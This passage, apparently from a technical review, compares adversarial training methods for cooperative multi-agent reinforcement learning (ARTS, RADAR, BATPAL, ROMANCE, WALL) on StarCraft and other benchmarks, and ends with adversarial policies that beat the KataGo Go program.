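The random draw keeps training manageable. In a team of 16 with four antagonists, each loyal agent could face 1,365 groups of antagonists. ARTS trains only 32 policies, two for each position, and relies on the networks to generalise from the groups drawn. Both sides learn at the same time, whereas Pinto and colleagues trained them in turn.

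ARTS also has a version for the extreme case where only one agent is loyal. It relies on QMIX's monotonicity, which makes the other agents' worst joint action the one where each takes its own lowest-valued action. With ten hostile agents and ten actions each, finding it requires checking 100 values instead of ten billion combinations.

In a simulated factory, ARTS made teams more resilient to failures, and the antagonists it produced were useful for testing other teams. Its main weakness is that engineers have to fix the share of antagonists before they know how many agents will fail. A team that always trains with the same number of antagonists may cope badly with a different number.

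### Varying the number of antagonists

RADAR, introduced in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), randomly picks a new share of antagonists for every batch of ten episodes. One batch might have a single antagonist among 16 agents, and the next might have 12. RADAR updates the loyal policies after one batch and the antagonists' policies after the next.

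The team sizes change, but a mixing network like QMIX's requires a fixed number of agents. RADAR therefore uses the older method of adding up the agents' individual values, which works for any number of agents. It keeps one sum for the loyal agents and another for the antagonists. It also scales the reward by the share of loyal agents, so that episodes with many of them don't dominate the learning.

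Phan and colleagues tested RADAR with teams of four and eight predators hunting on a grid, and with teams of four and 16 agents in a factory. Each factory agent had to visit a series of machines and leave by an exit, and the agents could block each other on the conveyor belts. In one test, the researchers replaced half the team with loyal agents from a different training run. In others, they replaced a quarter, half or three quarters with antagonists from different runs. They took the worst result across these tests as the team's worst-case performance.

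RADAR had the best worst-case performance in three of the four settings. In the smallest hunting task, three ordinary methods did about as well. When working with unfamiliar loyal agents, RADAR was slightly behind the ordinary methods in three settings and ahead of them in the 16-agent factory. M3DDPG came last in every setting on both measures. Preparing for every teammate to turn hostile therefore made teams worse, even when most of their members were hostile.

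A larger team should be more resilient, because the other agents can cover for one that fails. This was true of teams trained with RADAR in both tasks. The ordinary teams did especially badly in the larger factory, perhaps because each extra agent is also an obstacle when its teammates haven't learned to work around it.

The same experiments show why a fixed share of antagonists is a problem. Phan and colleagues trained versions of RADAR with no antagonists, with antagonists as half the team, and with only one loyal agent. Training without antagonists did better on average than training with half in the four-agent factory, but worse in the 16-agent factory, although the task was the same. The version with one loyal agent improved fastest at first, then got worse as the antagonists learned to trap that agent. RADAR with a random share ranked first or second throughout, without tuning.

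The tests favour RADAR somewhat. The hostile test agents came from fixed-share versions of RADAR, so teams trained with RADAR had practised against similar opponents. The test agents also had not trained against the particular teams they faced, so an attacker that had might do more damage than the "worst case" in these tests.

### Learning whom to trust

ARTS and RADAR train loyal agents that do not explicitly estimate which teammates are hostile. In the example, such an agent has to commit to A or C, whereas an agent that watches its teammates can start with C and switch to A after seeing enough good behaviour.

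Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, built a method on this idea. Before each episode, chance assigns every agent a type, loyal or hostile, and $\theta$ lists the types. The agents know how likely each list is but not which one is true. Let $V_\theta$ be the team's expected reward given the types. Earlier methods in effect looked for the policy that achieves

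$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\min_{\nu} V_\theta\big],$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the probability of the types before the episode begins. Li and colleagues replace it with $p(\theta \mid H)$, the probability given the history $H$ of what the agent has seen so far:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\big[\min_{\nu} V_\theta\big].$$

The difference is easy to see in the example. Say the teammate is hostile with probability 0.2, so the agent begins with C. It then sees the teammate do something that loyal agents do 90% of the time and hostile ones 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hostility falls to

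$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.45}{0.2 \times 0.45 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.11,$$

which is below the threshold of 0.125, so the agent switches to A. One observation was enough to restore full cooperation.

Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a policy based on updated beliefs does at least as well as one based on the initial probabilities, because the beliefs approach the truth. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. An agent that behaves loyally until it attacks gives no warning. Sun and Wang found the same difficulty with attackers that hold back.

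A deployed agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, because it doesn't know how every teammate behaves. Each agent therefore has a belief network that uses the agent's history to estimate the probability that each teammate is hostile. The simulator records which teammates are actually hostile, and these records serve as training labels for the network. The agent's policy takes the estimate as an extra input. The adversary trains on more episodes than the team does, so that the team always faces something close to the strongest attack on its current policy.

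Several features of the training kept the agents from becoming too suspicious. Half of the episodes contained no adversary, and the rest contained exactly one, in a random position. Li and colleagues also saved a new version of the team only if it was more robust and earned no less when every agent was loyal.

They tested the method on a two-agent game, a four-agent food-collection task, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. For each finished team, they trained new adversaries that took over each member in turn. In all three tasks, the team earned close to the maximum possible under attack, and about as much as a team that was told which member was hostile. Without an attack, it did as well as an ordinarily trained team. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, including random behaviour and false observations, it beat the other methods by 5.81% in the two-agent game, 5.88%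 in food collection and 25.45% in StarCraft.

In the two-agent game, as with Xue and colleagues' filters, the best defence is to be unpredictable. In one state the agents score if their actions match, and in the other they score if their actions differ. A loyal agent that chooses at random scores half the time on average, or 50 points in 100 rounds, whatever its partner does. Li and colleagues point out that robust policies may therefore need some randomness, while a fully loyal team can always do its best without it.

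The StarCraft replays show what the beliefs add. In a team trained without them, the hostile marine moved forward, and two wounded teammates fell back as though help had arrived. This exposed a third, badly wounded marine, which the enemy killed at once. In the team with beliefs, a healthy marine shielded the wounded ones as they retreated, and the team still concentrated its fire. But this battle was a fairly easy test, because the team outnumbered its enemy by one and still had three marines against three when one member was hostile. It could therefore still cooperate in a cautious way, much like action C.

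### Adversaries with other aims

A faulty agent may not be trying to do harm, and an attacker may have a goal other than ruining the team's result. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that preparing only for the worst case leaves a team badly prepared for such agents. They add that the adversary learned in training is often not the worst possible one, because training gets stuck before finding it, and that a team can become too used to that adversary's style of attack.

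Their method, BATPAL, replaces the two types with a continuous range. At one end is a loyal agent, and at the other is one that wants the lowest possible team reward. In between are agents with any other goal. The team can't see a goal, but it can see the damage, so Kazari and Dán sort adversaries by their effect on a reference team from ordinary training. If this team earns $V_{max}$ when everyone is loyal, $V_{min}$ under the worst attack and $V$ under the attack in question, then the attack's severity is

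$$\eta = \frac{V_{max} - V}{V_{max} - V_{min}}.$$

If the reference team normally earns 100 and the worst attack leaves it with 20, an attack that leaves it with 70 causes a loss of 30 out of a possible 80, a severity of 0.375. BATPAL divides the severity scale into equal bands, four in the main experiments, so this attack falls in the second. ROMANCE and Wolfpack training, two other methods for teams, limit the attacker's budget instead.

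BATPAL then trains one adversary for each band. Each adversary looks for the attack that most harms the team being trained while keeping its effect on the reference team inside the band. A penalty that rises steeply near the band's edges enforces this limit. The limit prevents the mild adversaries from all turning into the same all-out attack, so the team meets different kinds of behaviour. As in Li and colleagues' method, a belief network estimates who is hostile, but BATPAL's network also estimates how severe the attack is.

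The bands limit how much a team can lose by being too cautious. In the example, the reference team scores at least 80 against every attack in the mildest of the four bands. If the team knows that an attack belongs to that band, a policy chosen to do as well as possible against the band's worst attack must also guarantee at least 80. The best possible result is 100, so the policy can fall short by at most 20. If there were only one band, the guarantee would be just 20 and the shortfall could be as large as 80. The formal result assumes that agents can see the full state.

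Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL in four environments against ten attackers. Four attackers came from BATPAL's own training, three came from the training of other robust methods, and three were new to every method. One of the test battles used the same five units as Lin and colleagues' attack. The win rates in that battle were as follows:

| Situation | Ordinary training | Li and colleagues' method | BATPAL | Trained against this attack |
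|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| New attack that minimises team reward | 0% | 35% | 72% | 75% |
| New attack that also tries to look normal | 10% | 27% | 52% | 83% |
| New attack that puts more weight on looking normal | 38% | 56% | 71% | 90% |

The last column shows that four loyal units can usually win despite a hostile fifth, if they have trained for it. Lin and colleagues' team lost nearly every battle when one Stalker acted at random. The two studies used different attacks and learning methods, but many of those losses probably happened because the other units had never learned to manage without the fifth.

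In this battle, at least one other robust method did better than BATPAL against four of the ten attackers, including the mildest one from BATPAL's own training. All methods faced the same ten attackers, so these results don't show how BATPAL would do against a new attacker trained on the finished team.

With no adversary present, BATPAL matched or slightly beat ordinary training in all four environments. Li and colleagues' method did about as well as ordinary training in three of them but fell behind in food collection, scoring 0.59 to ordinary training's 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale exaggerates the gap, since the actual rewards were about 0.60 and 0.73. Still, a team with beliefs can become too cautious, although Li and colleagues saw no such loss in their own version of the task.

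Kazari and Dán also removed parts of BATPAL to see which mattered. Without beliefs, the win rate against the new reward-minimising attack fell from 72% to 33%. It fell to 42% when the team trained against four fixed adversaries of varied severity instead of ones that kept learning within their bands. More surprisingly, it fell to 34% when the policy received the adversary's true type instead of an estimate. They argue that the type records only how severe an attack is, and two attacks of equal severity can call for different responses.

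## How much does adversarial training improve a team, and what does it cost?

RADAR, BATPAL and similar methods prepare a team for a member that may stay hostile for a whole episode. Other methods prepare it for brief interference, in which the adversary can override agents' actions only a few times per battle and every agent is otherwise loyal. Researchers have tested two of these methods, ROMANCE and WALL, alongside several older ones on the same six StarCraft maps, measuring both the gain in robustness and the loss of clean performance.

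### A varied population of attackers

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROMANCE, which gives the attacker a fixed number of strikes per battle, between four and eight depending on the map. Each strike forces one agent, for one time step, to take the action that its own Q-network rates lowest. Lin and colleagues had found Q-values a poor guide to the most harmful action, but relying on them means the attacker only has to learn which agent to strike, if any, at each step.

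An attacker with few strikes may waste them all at the start of the battle. Yuan and colleagues therefore penalise it for striking too readily. The attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-r_t - \lambda\, D_{KL}(v(\cdot \mid s_t, k_t)\,\|\,p_{ref})\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward, $k_t$ is the number of strikes left, and $v$ gives the probability of striking each agent or nobody. The reference distribution $p_{ref}$ puts almost all its probability on striking nobody, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from it.

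To vary the style of attack, ROMANCE trains several attackers at a time and rewards them for choosing different victims in the same situation. It also keeps an archive of earlier attackers, so that the team doesn't forget how to handle them. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a group of attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage to the current team.
2. Freeze the team and train the group further, which produces new attackers.
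3. Compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ enough, add the new one. Otherwise, keep one of the two at random. When the archive is full, delete the oldest attacker.
4. Freeze the attackers and train the team against them.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an ordinary QMIX team won about 95% of its battles when nobody attacked, averaged over the six maps, but only 32% against attackers that ROMANCE had produced in separate runs. Teams trained with ROMANCE won 96% without attackers and 83% against them. The replays show one reason for the difference. When a strike pulled a unit away from the group, the ordinary team kept advancing without it, while the ROMANCE team fell back and waited for it to return.

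This protection weakened when the attacker had more strikes than in training. On a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, the ROMANCE team trained against eight strikes per battle and won 81.6% of battles at that level. It won 66.7% against ten strikes and 41.5% against 14. The ordinary team's win rate fell from 26.7% to 2.8% over the same range, so adversarial training still helped a great deal.

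### Striking the teammates that come to help

A team can learn to cope with an attack on one agent by helping that agent. For example, if a wounded marine is forced into the open, a healthier one can step in front of it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that also targets the helpers. It picks an agent at random and replaces that agent's action with the one that most reduces $Q_{tot}$, the mixing network's estimate of the team's value. For the next three steps, it overrides the actions of the teammates most likely to respond.

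To find those teammates, the attacker first measures how much value the strike has cost the team:

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action that the team intended and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is the one that it took after the strike. The attacker then calculates how each teammate's action values would shift if the team took one learning step to make up for the loss. The team doesn't actually take this step. For each teammate $j$, the attacker converts the old values $Q_j$ and the shifted values $\tilde{Q}_j$ into probabilities and measures the difference between them:

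$$D_{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(Q_j)\ \|\ \text{softmax}(\tilde{Q}_j)\big).$$

The softmax function assigns higher probabilities to actions with higher values. The teammates with the largest differences become the next targets. Suppose two teammates each have two options. The shift raises a healer's probability of healing from 45% to 57%, but raises a distant marine's probability of firing only from 50% to 51%. The differences are about 0.03 and 0.0002, so the attacker targets the healer next.

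In one battle that Lee and colleagues examined, the team had seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, a flying unit that heals the others. The attack targeted the Medivac, a unit guarding the victim, and two units firing at the victim's enemies, and the victim died. A simpler rule, which targeted the agents whose observations were closest to the victim's, missed the Medivac and the guard, so those two units kept the victim alive.

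The attacker also has to choose when to begin. A network trained on past battles predicts how play will develop, and the attacker uses its predictions to estimate $\widehat{\Delta Q}_l$, the total loss of value if it begins at step $l$. It compares the present step $t$ with the 19 that follow and begins now with probability

$$P_t = \frac{\exp(\widehat{\Delta Q}_t / T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} \exp(\widehat{\Delta Q}_l / T)}.$$

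The constant $T$, called the temperature, controls how selective the attacker is. When $T$ is low, nearly all attacks come at the most damaging moments, and as it rises they spread out until they are almost even. Lee and colleagues got the most robust teams with an intermediate value of 0.5, because very selective attacks gave a team practice in too few situations.

WALL trains a team with QMIX while Wolfpack attacks interrupt its battles. The attacker uses the team's value estimates, so its choices change as the team improves. Because the attack needs white-box access to those estimates, it is more convincing as a training tool than as a threat.

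### How the methods compare

Lee and colleagues compared WALL with six other forms of training. Each took ordinary QMIX teams that had trained for one million steps and trained them for three million more. RARL is Pinto and colleagues' method, in which a single adversary keeps learning. RAP draws its adversary at random from a population. ERNIE penalises a policy whose actions change greatly when an observation changes slightly. The simplest alternative forces randomly chosen agents to take random actions at random times. The table shows average win rates over six maps, with five training runs on each.

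| Training | No attack | Random strikes | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random strikes | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

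WALL raised the win rate under the Wolfpack attack by 54 points, far more than the variation between training runs could explain. The attackers in that test came from separate runs, so they were new to the team, but they followed the same rules for choosing which agents to attack and when as the attackers WALL had trained against. The results against ROMANCE's attackers are more impressive, because WALL had never trained against them and still did better than ROMANCE, which had.

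Part of the Wolfpack attack's strength comes from how Lee and colleagues limited the attackers. They gave every attacker the same number of attack steps, but a Wolfpack attacker can override several agents in one step. On the map with the Medivac, eight steps allow two Wolfpack attacks. Each attack can override one agent in the first step and four in each of the next three, for a total of 26 actions across both attacks, while ROMANCE's attackers can override only eight.

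On two of the maps, the Wolfpack attack strikes only one helper at a time, so it makes the same number of strikes as ROMANCE's attackers. With three marines on each side, the ordinary team won 31% of games against Wolfpack and 66.5% against ROMANCE's attackers. With three Stalkers against three Zealots, it won 84.4% against Wolfpack and 72.4% against ROMANCE's attackers. The second difference is within the variation between runs, but the two maps together don't show that Wolfpack is the stronger attack when the number of strikes is equal.

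WALL's teams also faced more attacks in training. On the Medivac map, they faced up to 52 overridden actions per battle, compared with eight in ROMANCE's published setting for that map. Some of WALL's lead may therefore come from the amount of practice. Lee and colleagues also trained teams against the same number of attacks, but chose which helpers to target and when to attack at random. On both maps where they tried this, the teams were clearly less robust to the Wolfpack attack than teams trained with the full method, so the choice of targets and timing matters too.

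A later comparison from the same group, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results. Every team trained for ten million steps. On the three smallest maps, WALL won an average of 91.6% of battles under the Wolfpack attack, compared with 48.2% for ordinary QMIX, but WALL lost most of its battles against a new attack introduced in that study.

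Win rates from different research groups are harder to compare, even for the same attack. On the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, with eight strikes per battle, ordinary QMIX won 26.7% of battles against ROMANCE's attackers in Yuan and colleagues' tests and 54% in Lee and colleagues'. Across all six maps, ROMANCE's advantage over ordinary QMIX was 51 percentage points in the first study and 18 in the second. Either the second group's ordinary teams were better or its copies of the attackers were weaker. The measured benefit of a method therefore depends heavily on who trained the opponents.

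### What happens when nobody attacks

The gains in robustness usually came with little or no loss of clean performance, meaning performance without an adversary. WALL's clean win rate was slightly higher than ordinary QMIX's. ROMANCE's was 1.7 points lower than QMIX's in Lee and colleagues' comparison but about a point higher in its designers' own tests, where it did significantly better than QMIX on one map, significantly worse on another, and about the same on the other four.

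RARL was the clearest exception, with a clean win rate of 92.5%, but its results varied so much between runs that the average is misleading. On a map with nine units a side, it averaged 84% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points. Four runs near 99% and one near 24% would produce those figures. If that is what happened, most teams lost no performance and one failed to learn the task properly. An engineer with enough time and computing power could avoid that loss by training several teams and discarding the failures.

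However, Yuan and colleagues found a more consistent loss. Without an attack, RARL did worse than ordinary QMIX on five of the six maps and averaged 87%, compared with 95% for QMIX. They blame RARL's focus on the worst case, which makes the team too pessimistic. The example with actions A, B and C showed the same loss from caution. ROMANCE and WALL probably avoid most of it because their attackers interfere only briefly. The team can still practise full cooperation during the rest of the battle, and it learns to change its behaviour when something goes wrong.

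Adversarial training also did little harm to performance without an attack in a quite different task. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents had to find their way across an eight-by-eight grid while an attacker falsified their observations. In the worst of 21 attack settings, ordinarily trained agents succeeded 2.5% of the time and adversarially trained agents 59.2%. Without an attack, the success rates were 95.8% and 96.7%. Each setting had only 30 episodes, so if the study counted each agent's journey separately, as the percentages suggest, the difference without an attack is one extra arrival in 120.

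The same study added a second technique, smoothing, which trains agents to make the same decisions when random noise is added to their observations. This raised the worst result to 77.5% and left clean performance at 95%, but the average over all 21 settings improved by only 2.4 points. Smoothing mainly helped in the settings where the agents were weakest, a benefit that matters most if the attacker can choose the setting.

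### Random disturbance is a strong competitor

Training with random strikes needs no second learner, archive or planner, yet in Lee and colleagues' comparison it did better against the Wolfpack attack than any of the older adversarial methods. It raised the win rate under that attack from 39.4% to 63.5%, a gain of 24 points compared with WALL's 54, and did not reduce performance when there was no attack.

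One possible reason is that random strikes create a wide range of situations. A learned attacker tends to keep striking at the few moments when it does the most damage, so the team gets little practice with other situations. WALL's results at different temperatures fit this explanation, as does the finding that picking the first victim at random produced more robust teams than always picking the agent whose loss would hurt most.

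Random training's lead over ROMANCE is less reliable than it looks from the averages. It did better on three maps and worse on the other three, and its win rate varied by about 30 points between runs on two of the six. Lee and colleagues also repeated the comparison with two other learning methods in place of QMIX. With value decomposition networks, RAP's win rate under the Wolfpack attack was 65% and random training's was 61.5%. RAP was also ahead with QPLEX, a more flexible method related to QMIX. In the group's 2026 study, teams trained with random actions and ROMANCE teams had nearly equal win rates on the three smallest maps, at 66% and 67.7%.

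Random training also offers weaker protection against attackers that choose their targets well. Against ROMANCE's attackers, it scored about ten points below ROMANCE in Lee and colleagues' tests and 30 points below in Yuan and colleagues'. It therefore can't replace adversarial training when engineers know what sort of attack to expect. But it needs so few resources that any new method should have to outperform it, including against attacks that neither has seen. If a method is compared only with ordinary QMIX, its improvement could come merely from exposure to unusual situations.

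### Too much pressure spoils learning

More severe attacks do not always make training more effective, as Pinto and colleagues had already found with robots. Lee and colleagues saw the same with eight marines a side. Teams became more robust as the number of helpers under attack rose from one to three, but did worse when it rose to four. Two Wolfpack attacks per battle worked best, and with more, teams had difficulty learning any defence. The ten-unit team with the Medivac could cope with more pressure, and did best with four helpers under attack and four attacks per battle, the largest number of attacks tested. On both maps, follow-up strikes lasting three steps worked best, and a fourth step reduced robustness.

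The right amount of pressure thus depends on the task, and win rates don't reflect the work of finding it. Engineers using WALL have to tune the number of attacks, helpers and follow-up steps, as well as the temperature, and they must train another team for each trial. The planner also adds computation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks, but report that their method beat those based on attacking one agent at a time at every setting they tried.

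Another approach is to increase the pressure gradually. IBAL, the method in the 2026 study, disrupts the cooperation between two groups of agents by hiding them from each other and overriding some of their actions. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles, IBAL raises the maximum probability of these overrides by a tenth. With eight marines a side and one of them disabled, teams trained this way did better than teams that faced a fixed, low probability. The size of the disrupted group still had to be adjusted by hand. The team of two Stalkers and three Zealots learned best when that group had at most one agent, while the eight marines could learn with up to four.

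### Does the training make a team better when it is not attacked?

WALL's clean win rate in the table is 0.7 points higher than ordinary QMIX's, but this may not mean that adversarial pressure improved the team's cooperation in general. One of the replays seems to suggest that it did, since more units survived a battle that WALL fought under attack than one that ordinary QMIX fought undisturbed.

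The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.56 points for QMIX and 0.53 for WALL. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that if both methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in 12. Random strikes also produced a clean win rate of 99.3%, only 0.1 points below WALL's, so even if the gain over ordinary QMIX is real, it doesn't seem to require a clever adversary.

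These maps also leave almost no room for improvement. A team that already wins 98.7% of its battles can gain at most 1.3 percentage points, so the comparison could not have shown a large benefit.

Other tests show some larger gains without an attack. On the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, Yuan and colleagues' ordinary team won 92.8% of games without an attack, and their ROMANCE team won 97.9%. A team trained against random attacks did just as well, at 98%. The researchers suggest that weak or random attacks help a team explore more ways to play. In the 2026 study, the ordinary team of eight marines also won 92.8%, and adding random noise to the agents' observations raised this to 98%.

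Both gains are well above the variation between runs. But in Lee and colleagues' 2025 tests, ordinary QMIX won 98% of games on the first map and 97.6% on the second without any disturbance. So disturbance seems to have helped teams whose ordinary training had gone less well, and a better ordinary run achieved the same result. Pinto and colleagues' walking robots may have benefited in the same way.

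Harder tasks should give a clearer answer, because ordinary teams win less often and have more to gain. SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft tests, is harder because it changes the units and their starting positions from battle to battle. The 2026 study reports that IBAL had a higher clean win rate there than the other methods. This is better evidence for a general improvement than WALL's 0.7 points, but the group that reported it also designed IBAL and tuned its settings for these tasks.

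## Does a team hardened against one attack withstand others?

WALL's teams won more than 90% of their battles against the Wolfpack attack but lost most of their battles against a newer attack from the same research group. Most studies of robust teams can't reveal such a gap because they test each team against only a handful of attacks in one or two games. The 2025 study in which Li and colleagues separated robustness from resilience was much broader, covering 13 kinds of disturbance in tasks based on robots, road traffic and power grids.

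### 13 disturbances in 18 tasks

In six of the tasks, two simulated robot hands work together, for example to stack blocks or throw an object from one palm to the other. In another six, four-rotor drones fly in formation or swap positions without colliding. Three are traffic tasks, such as timing the lights on a grid of 25 junctions. In the last three, between six and 38 agents adjust the output of solar power equipment to keep a power grid's voltage within safe limits.

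Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that gives every agent its own network. They started from default training settings and changed one of 15 at a time, which produced 34 versions. They trained each version five times on each task, for a total of 3,060 teams, none of which trained against an adversary.

Six of the disturbances falsify observations and six alter actions. Each group includes random noise, a greedy attack that picks the most harmful change at each step, and a learned attack that plans over the whole episode. Each of these has two versions, one that affects every agent slightly and one that affects a single agent more strongly. The remaining disturbance changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles or raising the demand for electricity, and its score is the worst result from 50 random variations.

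Li and colleagues measured each team's reward without any disturbance, under each disturbance and after each disturbance had ended. They took 27 measurements per team, or 82,620 in total. They call each measurement an experiment, so the number of trained teams is much smaller than the number of experiments. The work took about 230,000 hours of GPU time.

### When better cooperation is enough

Li and colleagues found that teams with higher clean rewards were usually more robust too. They calculated this correlation separately for each disturbance, and it fell almost linearly as the damage to performance increased. The same was true of resilience.

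This pattern is partly unavoidable, because a test with very slight noise is nearly the same as a test with none, and a team will score similarly on both. Engineers who expect only mild disturbances can still concentrate on making the team cooperate well, but those who expect severe ones need to prepare for them separately.

Disturbed actions fitted the pattern poorly, mainly because MADDPG's teams withstood them unusually well. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so these teams had already trained with similar disturbances. The random strikes in the StarCraft experiments prepared teams in the same way. MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were false. Li and colleagues attribute this to their centralised critics, but MADDPG also has centralised critics, so the explanation is incomplete.

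### Robustness to one disturbance may not carry over

Teams that withstood one kind of false observation often withstood others, but this predicted less well how they would cope with disturbed actions or a changed environment. Teams that coped with a small disturbance to every agent also did not reliably cope with a large disturbance to one. A drone swarm might therefore fly well when all its motors are slightly erratic but fail when a single drone's position sensor is badly wrong.

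Li and colleagues' statistical tests support the claim that correlations were lower between these groups of disturbances than within them, but not their description of the groups as uncorrelated. Robustness to one disturbance can be some evidence of robustness to another, but not enough to replace a second test.

None of the 3,060 teams had trained against an adversary, so any robustness they showed was a by-product of ordinary training. Li and colleagues also point to two methods that deliberately harden teams. M3DDPG prepares agents for small changes in everyone's behaviour, but its teams fail when one agent's behaviour changes a lot. The 2023 method in which agents estimate who is hostile prepares them for hostile actions, but its teams remain vulnerable to false observations.

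### What ordinary training settings can do

Most of the 15 settings have nothing to do with adversaries. They include the size of the networks, how much the team explores, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes a network. Researchers usually choose them to maximise performance without an attack and don't change them afterwards. In nine of the 18 tasks, changing one setting affected the results more than switching to a different learning algorithm did.

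When Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, clean performance rose by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. Applying the same settings to ERNIE, one of the robust methods in the StarCraft comparison, raised its clean performance by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. The ERNIE figures are averages for one robust method combined with three learning algorithms, so others may gain less.

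The percentages are easy to misread. To judge individual settings, Li and colleagues compare the change in reward with what default training had achieved:

$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

Suppose that under some disturbance an untrained team scores 20 and a team trained with default settings scores 60. If the averages above are percentages of that 40-point difference, a gain of 34.78% adds about 14 points and raises the score to about 74. When default training has improved the score very little, even a small further gain is a huge percentage, so Li and colleagues limit the influence of such extreme values before averaging.

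Two of their recommendations worked both alone and together: letting the critic learn faster than the policies, and saving the team at intervals during training to keep the best version instead of the last. Robustness kept changing after clean performance levelled off, so the last version was often not the most robust. Choosing the best saved version raised robustness by 13.62% but clean performance by only 2.85%, so an engineer who watched only the clean reward would have had little reason to choose it.

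Other recommendations are less certain. Leaky ReLU, a small change to how each artificial neuron responds to negative inputs, helped when it was the only change but had a slightly negative effect in an analysis of combined settings. The best choice also depends on the task. Giving each agent its own network instead of a shared one lowered the average reward from 18.6 to 11.6 in a StarCraft battle with three marines a side. The same change raised the reward from 19,273 to 28,280 in a task where six agents control the joints of a running robot.

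### How much of a gain from adversarial training could be tuning?

Li and colleagues' own gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the best settings using the same kinds of scores that they then reported. If 20 settings were equally good but chance made their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the one with the highest score would on average look about 19 points better than it is. The ERNIE result is less exposed to this problem, because Li and colleagues chose the settings on ordinary teams and then trained new ERNIE teams with them, but the tasks and disturbances were the same.

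Some of the gain in robustness also comes from the team being better overall. If a default team scored 100 without a disturbance and 60 with one, and an untrained team scored 0, the average gains from tuning would raise the default team's scores to about 153 and 81. The tuned team would score higher under disturbance but keep only 53% of its undisturbed score, compared with 60% before tuning.

The StarCraft results allow a rough estimate of how much tuning could explain. Under the Wolfpack attack, ordinary QMIX has a win rate of 39.4%. A relative gain of 34.78% from tuning would raise that to about 53%, which accounts for 14 points of WALL's 54-point lead. A relative gain of 65.83% would raise ERNIE's win rate from 50.5% to about 84%, above every method except WALL.

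These are illustrations, not estimates, because Li and colleagues did not test QMIX and measured gains in reward rather than battles won. The default settings for StarCraft are also probably closer to the best ones, because researchers have spent years tuning methods for that game. Still, the calculation suggests that tuning is unlikely to explain all of WALL's lead over ordinary training, but could easily change the ranking of robust methods that are only a few points apart.

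A fair comparison would give every method the same number of trial runs for tuning. Li and colleagues compare each method with its own default version, so their percentages don't show whether a tuned ERNIE team is still more robust than a tuned ordinary one. In the StarCraft experiments, WALL's designers tuned the number and length of its attacks, settings that an ordinary team doesn't have.

### A Go program with a patched weakness

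Tuning a defence better cannot show whether it will survive an attacker that adapts to it. The most thorough evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

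The attacker could make only legal moves. During training, it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained the attacker by having it play KataGo repeatedly. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first played early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

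The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against the patched program won 95.7% of games, even when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move. Testing with only the earlier attacker would have missed this weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker was not a strong player in general, since it lost to human amateurs.

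One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. Without any retraining, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs.

### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After the attacker trained further against the improved program, it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same attack.

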